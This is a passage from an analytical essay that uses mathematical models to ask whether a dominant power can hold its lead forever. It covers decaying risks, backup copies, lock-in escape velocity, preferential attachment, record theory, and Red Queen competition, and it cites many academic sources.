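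The sum is finite whenever the risk falls as 1/t raised to a fixed power even slightly above 1, but the chance of lasting forever may still be tiny. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures the total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. Counted in decades, the right-hand leader's total is 1.64. If the risk fell as 1/t^1.01, the total would be about 100 decades, and the leader would have a 37% chance of lasting forever. If the risk fell as 1/t^1.001, the total would be about 1,000 decades, and the chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

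### Getting safer without ever being safe

Lindy's law holds that the longer something like a technology has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies this to signals from alien technologies. It shows that if expected future life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law, and the risk of ending at any given moment falls in inverse proportion to age. Suppose an empire that has lasted 1,000 years can expect another 1,000 on average. It then has a one in four chance of reaching 2,000 years and a one in a million chance of reaching a million. If the empire obeyed Lindy's law forever, its risk of falling would keep shrinking, but it would still be certain to fall eventually.

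Risk can also fall and then level off. In *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010), a firm closes if it shrinks below a minimum size, and it can also fail at any time for reasons unrelated to its size. Its total failure rate eventually declines with age, but never below the constant rate of these unrelated failures. However small that constant rate is, the cumulative risk grows without limit over time, so the firm is certain to fail eventually.

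In a group of leaders, the average risk of being displaced can fall even if no leader becomes safer. Suppose half of them have a 10% risk per decade and half have a 0.1% risk. After 500 years, nearly all the survivors come from the safer half, so the average risk has dropped from about 5% to about 0.15%. It then approaches 0.1% but never goes below it, so every leader is eventually displaced. A falling failure rate in historical data therefore doesn't show that any leader's own risk is falling.

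One-off dangers matter much less for permanence than continuing ones, because only an endless series of dangers can cut the chance of lasting forever to zero. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg calls the continuing kind "state risks" and the one-off kind "transition risks". A single succession crisis with a 20% chance of displacing the right-hand leader in the table would cut its chance of lasting forever from 98% to 79%.

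### Backup copies

A regime can make a risk fall quickly by keeping more and more copies of whatever has to survive, such as its constitution or the AI system that enforces it. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any decade, and the regime replaces lost copies at the end of the decade. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing them all in a decade is 10% with one copy, 1% with two and 0.1% with three.

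If information is kept in a fixed number of copies, the risk of losing it each year stays constant, so it will eventually be lost. Eubanks showed that adding one copy a year is enough to give it a chance of lasting forever. That chance is 29% even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing every year.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that a system can survive indefinitely even if the number of copies grows only in proportion to the logarithm of time. The owner then adds a copy each time the system's age multiplies by a fixed factor. If each copy has a chance μ of being destroyed per period, that factor must be less than 1/μ. With a 10% risk per decade, it must be less than ten.

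If the owner starts with one copy and adds another after 1 decade, 10 decades, 100 decades and so on, each stretch between additions is ten times as long as the one before, with a tenth of the risk per decade. Every stretch therefore adds about 0.09 to the total risk, which grows without limit. The chance of survival is 44% at a billion years but zero in the long run. If the owner instead adds a copy each time the age grows by a factor of 3.2, each stretch adds only about a third as much risk as the one before, so the total is finite and the chance of lasting forever is 87%. After a billion years, the first scheme has 9 copies and the second has 17.

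If the risk to each copy is already falling as 1/t, even one backup can be enough to give a leader a chance of lasting forever, because the risk of losing both copies in the same decade falls as 1/t². With a backup that failed independently, the middle leader in the table would have a 99.98% chance of lasting forever instead of no chance.

### What copies can't protect against

All this depends on the copies failing independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "a very hard problem" in practice. Partial dependence only raises the number of copies required. If half of all copies always fail together, the owner needs about twice as many. Even if dependence meant squaring the number, 17 copies would become 289, still very few for a system a billion years old.

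Extra copies don't protect against an event that destroys all of them at once. If such an event has a one in a million chance of happening per decade, the system will last at most 10 million years on average. With the 10% risk above, seven copies are enough to make losing them all to independent accidents less likely than that, so further copies add almost nothing. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in reality. Some are internal, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, and the owner can reduce these by running several independent replacement systems. Others are external, and the last of these may be that matter itself eventually becomes too unstable to store information.

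Eubanks suggests making copies that differ from one another, as living things do, so that no single threat kills them all. But a ruler who spread varied copies of itself across space could be creating rivals. Eubanks warns that self-replicating space probes could come back and compete with the civilisation that sent them if they evolved, but might fail to adapt to unexpected conditions if they couldn't change.

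Copies also protect a system only from being destroyed, and a leader can lose its position without being destroyed. All 17 copies of the leader's AI share the risk of being overtaken, because if a rival develops a better weapon, they all become inferior on the same day.

### A billion years and forever

In a discussion of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Trammell asked how much storage billion-year stability would take, and Finnveden worked through an example. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its essential data in different places. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and the institution replaces lost copies within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is one in 10¹⁵, so the data has a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years. But if the number of copies stays at five, the daily risk stays constant, and the chance of survival falls to 69% over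 a trillion years and 3% over 10 trillion.

Finnveden also wanted each copy to store every bit five times to correct small errors, bringing the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to competitors that didn't. Finnveden replied that it might need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. The extra storage needed to preserve information is therefore unlikely to determine whether dominance can last, even over a billion years.

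### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last a million years even if it was secure for only the first few when it took power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* had already described a ruler who gradually invests in stability, and added that later stages might take few resources because the regime would already have done one-time work such as setting up central enforcement.

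MacAskill doesn't say how likely "very likely" is, and the long-run result depends on whether that likelihood rises from one stage to the next. Suppose the chance of failure is 5% at every stage, or that it starts at 5% and halves each time:

| Time from the start | Stages needed | Survival if each stage has a 5% chance of failure | Survival if the chance of failure halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
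| 70 years | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 1 million years | 17 | 42% | 90% |
| 1 billion years | 27 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 trillion years | 37 | 15% | 90% |
| Forever | Infinitely many | 0% | 90% |

If the chance of failure stays at 5% per stage and each stage is twice as long as the last, the risk per year halves each time the regime's age roughly doubles. This is the 1/t case again, so the regime will eventually be displaced. If the chance of failure also halves with each stage, the risk per year falls as 1/t², and the regime could last forever. A smaller improvement may not be enough. If the chance of failure in the *n*th stage were 5%/*n* (5%, 2.5%, 1.67% and so on), the regime would have an 82% chance of lasting a billion years but no chance of lasting forever.

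The version MacAskill needs depends on his conclusion. He wants to show that events this century could have effects lasting, in expectation, for "a meaningful fraction as long as civilisation lasts". If civilisation lasts a billion years, a constant 5% is enough, because the regime would rule for more than a quarter of that time on average. He also says that leaders could achieve "indefinite lock-in" this way. If that means forever, he needs the chances of failure to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and he gives no argument that they would.

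The same difference affects his claim that the "point of no return" could come early. If the chance of failure halves at each stage, a regime that survives its first 70 years has nearly a 99% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 5%, no such point exists, and a regime that has ruled for a million years is as likely to fail at its next stage as it was at its first.

The stages may also fail for reasons unrelated to the regime's strength. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes that a short pause for reflection could likewise lead to longer ones. Jacob Watts pointed out in a comment that the version about a government entrenching itself assumes the government's motives stay constant. MacAskill accepts elsewhere that a dictator might choose to give up power. The chance of that would also have to shrink from stage to stage.

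### What innovation and rivalry would have to be like

A leader faces many kinds of risk, and their combined total over time is finite only if the total for each kind is finite. Whether permanent dominance is possible therefore depends on the risk that falls most slowly. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could nearly eliminate several old causes of instability, including the deaths of rulers, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor their territory. He is less confident that it could do the same for competition between societies, because rivals would have advanced technology too.

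The risk of being displaced is easier to analyze per invention than per year. If every major invention has a 1% chance of letting a rival overtake the leader, the leader has a 37% chance of surviving 100 inventions and almost no chance of surviving 1,000, whether they take a decade or a million years. Dominance can last through endless innovation only if the risk per invention falls fast enough that the risks from all inventions add up to a finite total. A risk proportional to 1/*n* for the *n*th invention would fall too slowly.

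The risk of being displaced could fall over time if the leader gained more from each invention than its rivals did. In the earlier example of a leader with a 51% chance of taking each next step, the lead tends to grow, so the chance that a run of bad luck will wipe it out keeps shrinking. The risk would not keep falling if inventions that made existing leads irrelevant arrived at a steady rate.

Better safeguards could also reduce the risk, but they would have to improve faster than the danger grew. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards cut risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is 0.5, the risk summed over all time is 2 and the chance of lasting forever is 14%. If k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster technological growth can therefore make a permanent reign impossible, even though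 the safeguards improve as before.

A leader might respond by stopping innovation altogether. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses especially high confidence that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. But stagnation keeps the remaining risks at their current level instead of reducing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, in the case of existential risk, a society that stops at any level of risk above zero has no chance of surviving forever.

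Rivalry might fade for other reasons. Karnofsky suggests that one power could take over early, that the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or that settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack. Dividing up the galaxy would leave several powers rather than one dominant one. Easy defence would protect a leader from invasion, but it would also protect any settlement that broke away.

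A leader that kept expanding would have more settlements to keep loyal. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of settlements can grow at most in proportion to t³, where t is time. If it grew that fast, and any settlement could start a revolt that toppled the leader, the risk from each settlement would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴ for the leader to have any chance of lasting forever.

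## How new competitors displace a leader, or fail to

In most of the models so far, the modeller chose the leader's risk of losing its position. In models where newcomers keep arriving, that risk follows from how they compete. A newcomer's small size is a disadvantage if users flock to whoever is already big, but if users choose whatever is best, the newcomer only has to be better than everything that came before.

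### When size attracts growth

In a model of the web, new sites join one at a time, and each links to one existing site, usually a popular one. As in the urn models, a site with k links has a pull of f(k), and its chance of getting the next link is proportional to that pull. But the urn models had a fixed set of competitors, while here every step adds a site that might overtake the leader.

Galashin (2018), in *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model*, proved that if the pull is k, a single site still eventually takes first place and keeps it forever, with probability one. The same is true of any pull that grows without limit and never gets less steep as k rises, such as k².

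The proof starts with a newcomer with one link and a leader with many. Each extra link for the leader roughly halves the newcomer's chance of ever catching up. If a site's pull equals its number of links, k, that chance is 1 in 512 against a leader with 10 links and about 1 in 500,000 against a leader with 20. The leading site also gains links fast enough that the chances of all future newcomers add up to a finite total, so only a finite number of sites ever lead. Any two of those sites can be tied only finitely many times, so the leader eventually stops changing.

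Godrèche, Grandclaude and Luck (2009), in *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks*, simulated this network a million times, with up to 100,000 sites. On average, only about two sites ever led. The first site kept the lead throughout in 28% or 39% of runs, depending on how the network began. Lead changes eventually stop in any given network, but their average number grows without limit, by about one each time the network grows tenfold. This is because in rare runs two sites stay almost level for a very long time.

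This permanent lead falls far short of dominance. No newcomer ever overtakes the leader, but together the newcomers have far more links. The leader has about 2√n links in a network of n sites, which is 2% of all links at 10,000 sites and 0.2% at a million.

### How strong the pull has to be

*Persistence of Hubs in Growing Random Networks* (Banerjee and Bhamidi, 2021) gives the general condition for a permanent leader in a network where a site with k links gains new ones with probability proportional to f(k). Under some technical assumptions, one site leads forever if the sum 1/f(1)² + 1/f(2)² + 1/f(3)² + … is finite, and no site does if it is infinite.

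The squares come from the luck in each site's growth. In an imaginary race like Oliveira's, a site with k links waits 1/f(k) on average for its next one, and the variance of that wait is 1/f(k)². The sum of these variances measures the total effect of luck on a site over the whole future. If the sum is finite, luck eventually stops mattering and the order of the sites settles, but if it is infinite, luck produces ever larger swings that eventually reverse any gap.

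| Pull of a site with k links | Sum of 1/f(k)² | Does one site lead forever? | Leader's long-run share of new links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (popularity doesn't matter) | Infinite | No | 0% |
| √k | Infinite | No | 0% |
| k^0.75 | 2.6 | Yes | 0% |
| k | 1.6 | Yes | 0% |
| k² | 1.1 | Yes | 100% |

A permanent leader can also dominate only if the sum of 1/f(k) is finite, as well as the sum of 1/f(k)². A pull such as f(k) = k² meets this requirement. The urn models have the same condition for monopoly, and the arrival of new competitors doesn't change it.

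When a site's popularity doesn't affect its chance of gaining new links, new leaders keep emerging. Godrèche and colleagues found that about 65% of lead changes in this case promote a site that has never led before. In a network of a million sites, the leader is on average about the 210th site to have joined. When a site's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to the number it already has (k), the leader is on average about the third site to have joined, however large the network gets.

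### Giants and fitter entrants

So far, each newcomer has arrived with a single link. Banerjee and Bhamidi also let newcomers arrive with many, as a large company might when it enters a new market. When the pull is k^0.75, a permanent leader still emerges if the chance that a newcomer has more than x links halves each time x rises by one, but not if that chance falls only as 1/x².

If a competitor with k links attracts new ones with a pull of k^0.75, and newcomers are ordinary, the leader's links grow only like (log n)^4, where n is the number of newcomers so far. If the chance that a newcomer's size exceeds x falls like 1/x², the largest newcomer grows much faster, like √n. New giants therefore keep arriving that are already bigger than the old leader could have become. With a pull of k, the leader's links also grow like √n, so such giants overtake it much more rarely, but they never stop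 doing so.

An occasional newcomer far larger than the rest ends a leader's reign, but a steady increase in the size of newcomers does not. Banerjee and Bhamidi proved that one site still leads forever if the pull is k raised to a power between ½ and 1 and the size of newcomers grows predictably, like any fixed power of log n. With such smooth growth, the leader has time to outgrow the newcomers.

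A newcomer can also be fitter, meaning it attracts more links than other sites of the same size. *A phase transition for preferential attachment models with additive fitness* (2020) distinguishes two versions of fitness. In one, a site attracts new links in proportion to its fitness multiplied by the links it already has, so the advantage compounds. Suppose ordinary sites have a fitness of 1 and the thousandth site to join has a fitness of 1.5. An ordinary site's links grow in proportion to n^0.5, where n is the number of sites in the network, while the fitter site's grow in proportion to n^0.75. The fitter site is certain to take the lead eventually, but with typical luck it does so only when the network has about 16 billion sites.

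If a fitter newcomer can always appear, no site leads forever. Under certain conditions, a fixed and sometimes large share of new links then goes to sites whose fitness is closer and closer to the maximum, but no single site keeps that share.

The other version adds a site's fitness to its number of links instead of multiplying the two. Fitness then works as a head start, which matters less as the leader grows. According to earlier results reviewed in *Persistent hubs in CMJ branching processes with independent increments* (Iyer, 2024), whether any site leads forever depends on how often newcomers have an exceptionally large head start.

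The sites in these models never die. *Random networks with preferential growth and vertex death* (2015) raised the question of whether a permanent leader could still emerge if sites could die. Lodewijks (2025), in *Preferential Attachment Trees with Vertex Death*, gives conditions similar to Banerjee and Bhamidi's under which one can, but only if a site has some chance of never dying. If a site gains links at a rate proportional to k, the number it already has, and dies at a constant rate, its risk of dying before it gets its next link falls as 1/k. These risks add up to infinity as k grows, so every site eventually dies and none can lead forever.

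### When quality decides

Suppose size gives no advantage and everyone uses the best product so far. An entrant then takes the lead exactly when its quality sets a new record, so the mathematical theory of records applies. Krug (2007) reviews the main results in *Records in a changing world*.

If every entrant's quality comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the nth entrant has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, because each of the first n is equally likely to be the best. The average number of leaders among the first n entrants is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 entrants and 14.4 for a million. This sum grows without limit, so every leader is eventually displaced as long as entrants keep arriving.

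New leaders emerge less and less often as more competitors enter. Whoever leads after 1,000 entrants has a one in two chance of still leading after 2,000, and a one in 1,000 chance of still leading after a million. Another leader is certain to come eventually, but the average number of entrants it takes to produce one is infinite.

That slowdown disappears if the number of entrants grows fast enough. If it doubles every decade, the latest decade's entrants make up about half of all entrants so far, so the chance that one of them takes the lead stays near 50% per decade. Krug describes how a researcher named Yang tried to explain the frequency of Olympic records this way. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% from one Games to the next. That growth would give each event about a 7% chance of a new record at each Games, much lower than the actual rate.

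### When entrants keep improving

Yang's result led other researchers to a model in which the athletes themselves improve. Suppose each entrant is better than the last by c on average, with the same random variation around the average. The chance that an entrant takes the lead then settles at a constant instead of falling towards zero. That constant is 1 − exp(−c/b) if the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose width is proportional to b.

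Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the exact chance for each entrant in the Gumbel case. If c is 1% of b, the chances are:

| Entrant | Chance of taking the lead without improvement | Chance with steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100th | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000th | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Millionth | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

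With improvement, the first million entrants would include about 10,000 leaders, compared with 14 without it. But over the first 100 entrants, the average number of leaders would be 5.7 with improvement and 5.2 without. A short history of changing leaders is therefore very little help in predicting whether leaders will keep being replaced at a steady rate.

July temperatures in the Spanish city of Zaragoza show how hard it is to tell the two cases apart. *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues, 2020) examines them from 1951 to 2019. The average daily high set seven records in those 69 years. A steady climate would produce 4.8 on average and could easily produce seven by chance. Fitting a line to all 69 temperatures shows the warming far more clearly than counting records does.

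The best entrants can also improve over time because quality becomes more variable. If the nth entrant's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and n, Krug's formula gives about 2,500 leaders among the first million entrants. If the range instead shrinks as a power of n, the number of leaders is finite, so the last one stays in the lead permanently.

Entrants might also get worse on average, perhaps because the easiest ideas go first. If quality falls by 1% of b per entrant in the Gumbel case, only about five entrants ever lead. Gouet and colleagues showed that a steady decline makes the number of leaders finite unless the upper tail of the distribution is so heavy that its average is infinite. With such a tail, an entrant good enough to overcome any steady decline eventually appears. Franke and colleagues had suspected that the number of leaders is always finite under a steady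 decline, but couldn't prove it.

### When entrants have to win by a margin

Customers may not switch for a tiny improvement, because switching takes time and money. If an entrant can take the lead only by beating the leader's quality by a fixed margin, how much that margin protects the leader depends on whether the leader learns from challengers that fail.

If a leader's quality stays the same and entrants don't improve on average, each entrant has the same chance of beating the leader by the required margin. When quality has no upper limit, that chance is above zero, so every leader is eventually displaced. But if quality lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.1, each new leader must be more than 0.1 better than the last. The lead can then change at most nine times, and no entrant can displace a leader whose quality is above 0.9.

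A leader that copies every failed challenger is harder to beat, because an entrant has to exceed the best of all earlier entrants by the margin. Gouet and colleagues call an entrant that does so a δ-record, where δ is the margin. If entrants don't improve on average, the number of lead changes is finite exactly when the following integral is finite:

∫ [p(x) / (1 − F(x))] × [(1 − F(x + δ)) / (1 − F(x))] dx

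F(x) is the chance that an entrant's quality is below x, and p(x) is the probability density at x. The first bracket gives the average number of ordinary records near quality x. The second is the chance that the next entrant to beat x does so by more than the margin. The integral over all qualities is therefore the average number of times the lead changes.

If quality follows an exponential distribution, an entrant that beats the best earlier entrant has the same chance of doing so by a given margin, however good that earlier entrant was. Requiring a margin equal to the distribution's average reduces the nth entrant's chance of taking the lead from 1/n to about 0.37/n. The first million entrants then include about 6 leaders instead of 14, but new leaders never stop appearing.

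A normal distribution has a thinner upper tail, so the second bracket shrinks rapidly as quality rises, and the integral is finite for any margin above zero. With a margin of one standard deviation, the lead changes hands about once on average over an infinite future. With a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, it changes hands about 100 times before a permanent leader emerges, and about half of those changes come after the first 10⁶⁰ entrants, too late for anyone alive to see.

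| Distribution of quality, without improvement | Lead changes if the leader stands still | Lead changes if the leader copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Finite | Finite |
| Normal | Endless | Finite |
| Exponential | Endless | Endless |

### What improvement does to the margin

Steady improvement among entrants removes nearly all of a leader's protection. If the leader doesn't improve, the average entrant eventually surpasses it by more than any fixed margin, so every leader is displaced, whatever the distribution of entrant quality. If the leader copies entrants, each new entrant needs a lucky jump above everything before it. But entrants' quality keeps rising along with the leader's, so the leader no longer reaches a level that entrants hardly ever match.

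For the Gumbel distribution, Gouet and colleagues found that an entrant's chance of displacing a copying leader settles at

1 / (1 + e^(δ/b) / (e^(c/b) − 1))

This is above zero for every margin, so the lead keeps changing hands forever. With c at 1% of b, as before, a leader's average reign is:

| Margin | Average reign |
|---|---|
| None | 100 entrants |
| b | 270 entrants |
| 5b | 15,000 entrants |
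| 10b | 2.2 million entrants |

A larger margin lengthens a leader's reign exponentially but never makes it permanent. If one new competitor enters each year, a margin of 10b would protect a leader for about two million years on average. This is again the metastable case, and the length of the reign depends heavily on a margin that would be hard to measure.

In one exceptional case, the first leader lasts forever. This happens when the leader copies each entrant's quality, the range of possible quality at any moment is bounded, and the margin by which an entrant must beat the leader is at least that range plus one step of improvement. Suppose the best possible entrant is always 1 point better than the worst possible one at the same moment, and both improve by 0.01 with each new entrant. An entrant can then be at most 1.01 points better than the previous one, whose quality the leader has already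 matched. A margin of 1.01 therefore keeps the leader safe even though quality rises without end.

The margin might also grow during a reign, as it does in Arthur's model, where each new user adds to the leader's advantage. If quality varies as in the Gumbel case and the margin rises by a fixed amount with each failed challenger, a copying leader has some chance of lasting forever, because the chance of a jump big enough to displace it shrinks exponentially. A leader that stands still has such a chance only if its margin grows faster than the quality of entrants.

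### An industry in which only newcomers innovate

In record theory, one entrant has the whole market until a better one appears. *Modeling Industrial Dynamics with Innovative Entrants* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 2000) describes an industry in which many firms coexist. New firms enter in every period, and each keeps the same technology for life, so only entrants innovate. The productivity of new entrants rises at a steady average rate, with random differences between firms. This is therefore a version of the model in which entrants improve but leaders don't.

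All firms sell at the same market price, which falls as the industry's capacity grows. Each firm reinvests part of its profit and loses part of its capital to wear and tear. A firm goes out of business when its capital falls below a minimum.

Winter and colleagues proved that every firm in their model dies in a finite time, with probability one. In one version, each generation of entrants needs less capital to produce the same output, so total capacity grows without limit and drives the price towards zero. Eventually, a firm with a fixed technology earns too little to replace its worn-out capital, and it shrinks until it dies.

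In another version, entrants save labour instead of capital, and total capacity stays within a fixed limit. More efficient entrants keep arriving, but the market has room for only so many firms, so most of them soon fail. An old firm invests less than any of these rivals, so it shrinks at least as fast as they do and cannot survive an endless succession of them.

In the simulations, 12 firms entered in each of 500 periods. In the version with improving capital, around 18% of the firms that left the market did so after six periods, while a few survived many times longer. Market shares kept shifting throughout. An earlier model by Winter and colleagues also produced constant shifts in market shares, although its entrants chose from a fixed set of technologies. Such shifts therefore do not by themselves show that technology is still improving.

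In the labour-saving version, firms can survive forever if the market expands without limit. Suppose the price never falls below some floor, and a firm with low enough labour costs can earn enough at that price to replace its capital and grow. That firm survives even though infinitely many better firms enter after it. But its market share shrinks to zero, so, like the leading website in a network where the pull is k, it survives without dominating.

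This model's weakness as an argument against permanent dominance is that its incumbents can't learn. Winter and colleagues admit that this assumption does "obvious violence" to the evidence that both incumbents and entrants innovate. They made it to isolate the effect of new firms.

In the simulation, the least efficient entrants need three times as much capital as the most efficient, and the technology available to entrants improves by at most 1% per period. If an incumbent copied every entrant, no newcomer could ever be more than about 3.03 times as efficient as the incumbent. If the incumbent also kept its customers unless a rival was more efficient by at least that factor, it would stay in front forever, even though innovation never stopped and nobody blocked entry by force. But it would have to copy every improvement, including any that made its existing factories and skills useless.

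## What a changing environment demands of a dominant power

A leader can stay in front by copying every improvement as long as everyone agrees on what counts as better. That condition holds in the models of steadily improving entrants, because quality there has a single scale. But a change in the environment can alter which traits win. Once aircraft could sink battleships, a navy with the best battleships gained little from building better ones.

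### Keeping up with a moving target

Suppose the best strategy at any moment is a point on a line, and it moves along the line at a steady speed *v*. The leader keeps adjusting its own strategy and closes a fraction *k* of the remaining gap per unit of time. The gap, *g*, then changes at the rate

dg/dt = v − kg

The leader makes up more ground as the gap *g* between its strategy and the best one widens. If the best strategy moves at speed *v* and the leader closes the gap at rate *k*, the gap stops growing once *kg* equals *v*, and the leader then trails by *v*/*k*. For example, if the best strategy moves 1 point a year and the leader closes the gap at a rate of 10% a year, the leader settles 10 points behind.

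Suppose rivals can displace the leader once the gap exceeds 20 points. A leader that closes the gap at a rate of 10% a year can then survive change of up to 2 points a year, which is 10% of 20. At 2.5 points a year, the gap would head towards 25 and pass 20 after 16 years. A leader that never adjusts has a *k* of zero, so it eventually falls however slowly the environment changes. It would last 20 years at 1 point a year, and 20,000 years at a thousandth of a point a year.

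Population geneticists have an equivalent limit, the critical rate of environmental change, above which a population can't adapt fast enough to survive. In the simplest version, a population adapts faster if it has more heritable variation or if selection is stronger. But stronger selection also makes any given gap between the population's traits and the ones its environment favors more deadly. Quadrupling the strength of selection makes adaptation four times as fast but halves the gap the population can tolerate, so the critical rate doubles.

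Random shocks remove the guarantee of permanence. Suppose they push the best strategy back or forward by about a point in a typical year, on top of its steady movement. For a leader that starts with no gap and can tolerate 20 points, the results are:

| Speed of change (points a year) | Gap the leader settles towards | Reign without shocks | Average reign with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Forever | 23 billion years |
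| 1 | 10 | Forever | 130,000 years |
| 1.5 | 15 | Forever | 190 years |
| 2.5 | 25 | 16 years | 15 years |

With shocks, the leader's position is metastable, because a long enough run of bad luck will push the gap past 20. Raising the speed of change from 0.5 to 1.5 points a year cuts the average reign by a factor of about 100 million, so a long record of stability in a slow period is little evidence of stability in a faster one. If the speed keeps growing, a leader with a fixed *k* is certain to fall even without shocks. If it started at 0.5 points a year and grew by 1% a year, the leader could no longer keep up after about 150 years.

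A leader also benefits if its rivals are slow to adapt. If a rival closes its gap with the environment at a rate of 20% a year, it trails by 5 points when the leader trails by 10. Doubling the speed of change doubles both gaps and therefore the rival's advantage. But the slowest to adapt doesn't always die out first. *Asymmetric competition impacts evolutionary rescue in a changing environment* models competing species and finds that the species in the lead occasionally does when resources or competition are lopsided. When a lagging species declines, it can also leave an opening behind it, and the other species may then evolve in the opposite direction to the environmental change.

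### Rivals that move the target

In a contest, the best strategy moves partly because rivals adapt. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared species in this position to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. (He wanted to explain why a species' risk of extinction seemed not to depend on its age.)

Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith turned the Red Queen metaphor into a model in 1984. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) explains that each species in the model has a "lag load", the distance between its present traits and the best ones for its present surroundings. A species with a larger lag load evolves faster. But when one species evolves, it changes the surroundings of the others and tends to increase their lag loads.

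The tracking model shows why this can lead either to endless change or to rest. Suppose North and South start with the same gap, each closes 10% of its gap a year, and every point that one moves shifts the other's best strategy by *b* points. If nothing else changes and *b* is 0.5, both gaps shrink by 5% a year and the two sides come to rest. If *b* is 1.5, both gaps grow by 5% a year until one side collapses. Only if *b* is exactly 1 do both sides keep moving forever with their gaps unchanged.

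Stenseth and Maynard Smith's model also includes the birth and extinction of species, which could keep the total effect of all the other species close to 1. Without this, a value so close to 1 would look like an unlikely coincidence. Species die out when gaps grow, leaving fewer to disturb the rest, while more survive when gaps shrink, which increases the disturbance.

Rivals also make outside change harder to follow. If technology moves everyone's best strategy by 1 point a year and *b* is 0.5, North and South each end up 20 points behind their best strategy instead of 10, because each also has to follow the other's adjustments.

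Whether species keep changing also depends on whether they can reach a best strategy. Stenseth and Maynard Smith treated the best strategy as an extreme that a species approaches but never attains, as if more speed or armour were always better. In 1987, Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues instead treated it as the best compromise between competing needs, such as speed and armour. Species can reach that compromise, and they then stop changing until something from outside disturbs the system.

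Vermeij and Roopnarine think rest is the normal condition. They point out that species often live well away from their optimum. Mussels, for example, grow faster and larger when they are always under water, but predators largely confine them to the shore between the tides. In terms of the tracking model, such species have a wide tolerance, so most changes in their surroundings don't force them to adapt.

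They also worked through a game with three species, in which each species pushes a trait of each of the others either up or down, giving 64 possible combinations. All three species keep changing in one direction forever in only three of these. In eight more, two species do so while the one that started the change stays put. In the other 53, every species either stands still or moves back and forth. But this count treats every combination as equally likely and every push as equally strong, so it doesn't show that Red Queen races are as rare in nature.

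The type of conflict matters too. According to *Running with the Red Queen*, competitors are unlikely to drive each other's evolution forever, because they tend to diverge and so compete less. Parasites and their hosts can't avoid each other this way. Companies can often retreat into separate niches, but two states that each want to rule the same territory are more like a parasite and its host.

Mahadevan and Fisher (2024), in *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, find that another deciding factor is whether competitors' effects on one another are reciprocal. In their models of microbes, new strains arrive one at a time, the community settles before the next arrival, and a strain that dies out can never return. If any two strains affect each other equally, some overall quantity rises with every change, so the community can't cycle. When strains compete through shared resources,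 any departure from this symmetry is enough to produce a Red Queen phase, in which strains keep replacing one another and newcomers' chances of getting in never decline.

When strains affect one another directly and the asymmetry is weak, an "oligarch" phase can appear instead, in which change keeps slowing down and a few strains come to make up a large part of the population. Even these strains are slowly replaced, so the phase resembles lasting dominance by a small group more than permanent dominance by any one strain.

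### Shocks that decide which institutions last

A political leader's environment includes the people who could remove the leader. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) models a society in which the environment determines who has power under each set of institutions and what each group gains from them. In every period, the environment may change at random. Any coalition with enough power can then change the institutions, taking into account what later coalitions will do. The model assumes that groups and institutions both fall on a single scale, such as left to right.

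Acemoglu and colleagues prove that society moves in only one direction along this scale between shocks, and that with probability one it eventually settles on institutions it never leaves. The institutions it settles on depend on when the shocks arrive and what they do.

One example is a country moving toward a "sufficiently democratic" constitution. A threat that arrives before the country reaches that threshold can reverse its progress. If the threat arrives afterward, democracy survives, and the country may even become more democratic in response. If reaching the threshold takes ten years and the threat has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the country has about a 60% chance of getting there first, and what happens in those ten years permanently determines its institutions.

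This result holds only if the threat leaves everybody's power and interests unchanged at the threshold and at every less democratic stage. The threat can then make further democracy more or less attractive, but it gives nobody a new reason or ability to go back.

A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect. In an example based on the Russian Revolution, a crisis gives a radical group the chance to seize power. If it represses every other group, it alone decides what happens next, so it can stay in power after the crisis has passed. Weaker radicals can be more eager to do this because they would control events under fewer kinds of institution, so they have more to lose by waiting. Fear of such a takeover can make moderates repress other groups too, although they wouldn't if there were no radicals.

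This permanence depends on the shocks ending. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the number of shocks is finite, so there is always a last one, and whatever society settles on afterwards is safe. They also prove that the model still has an equilibrium with infinitely many possible environments, but that theorem doesn't show that society ever settles down. If there were a fixed chance each year of a shock that could overturn even a fully democratic constitution, that constitution would eventually fall too.

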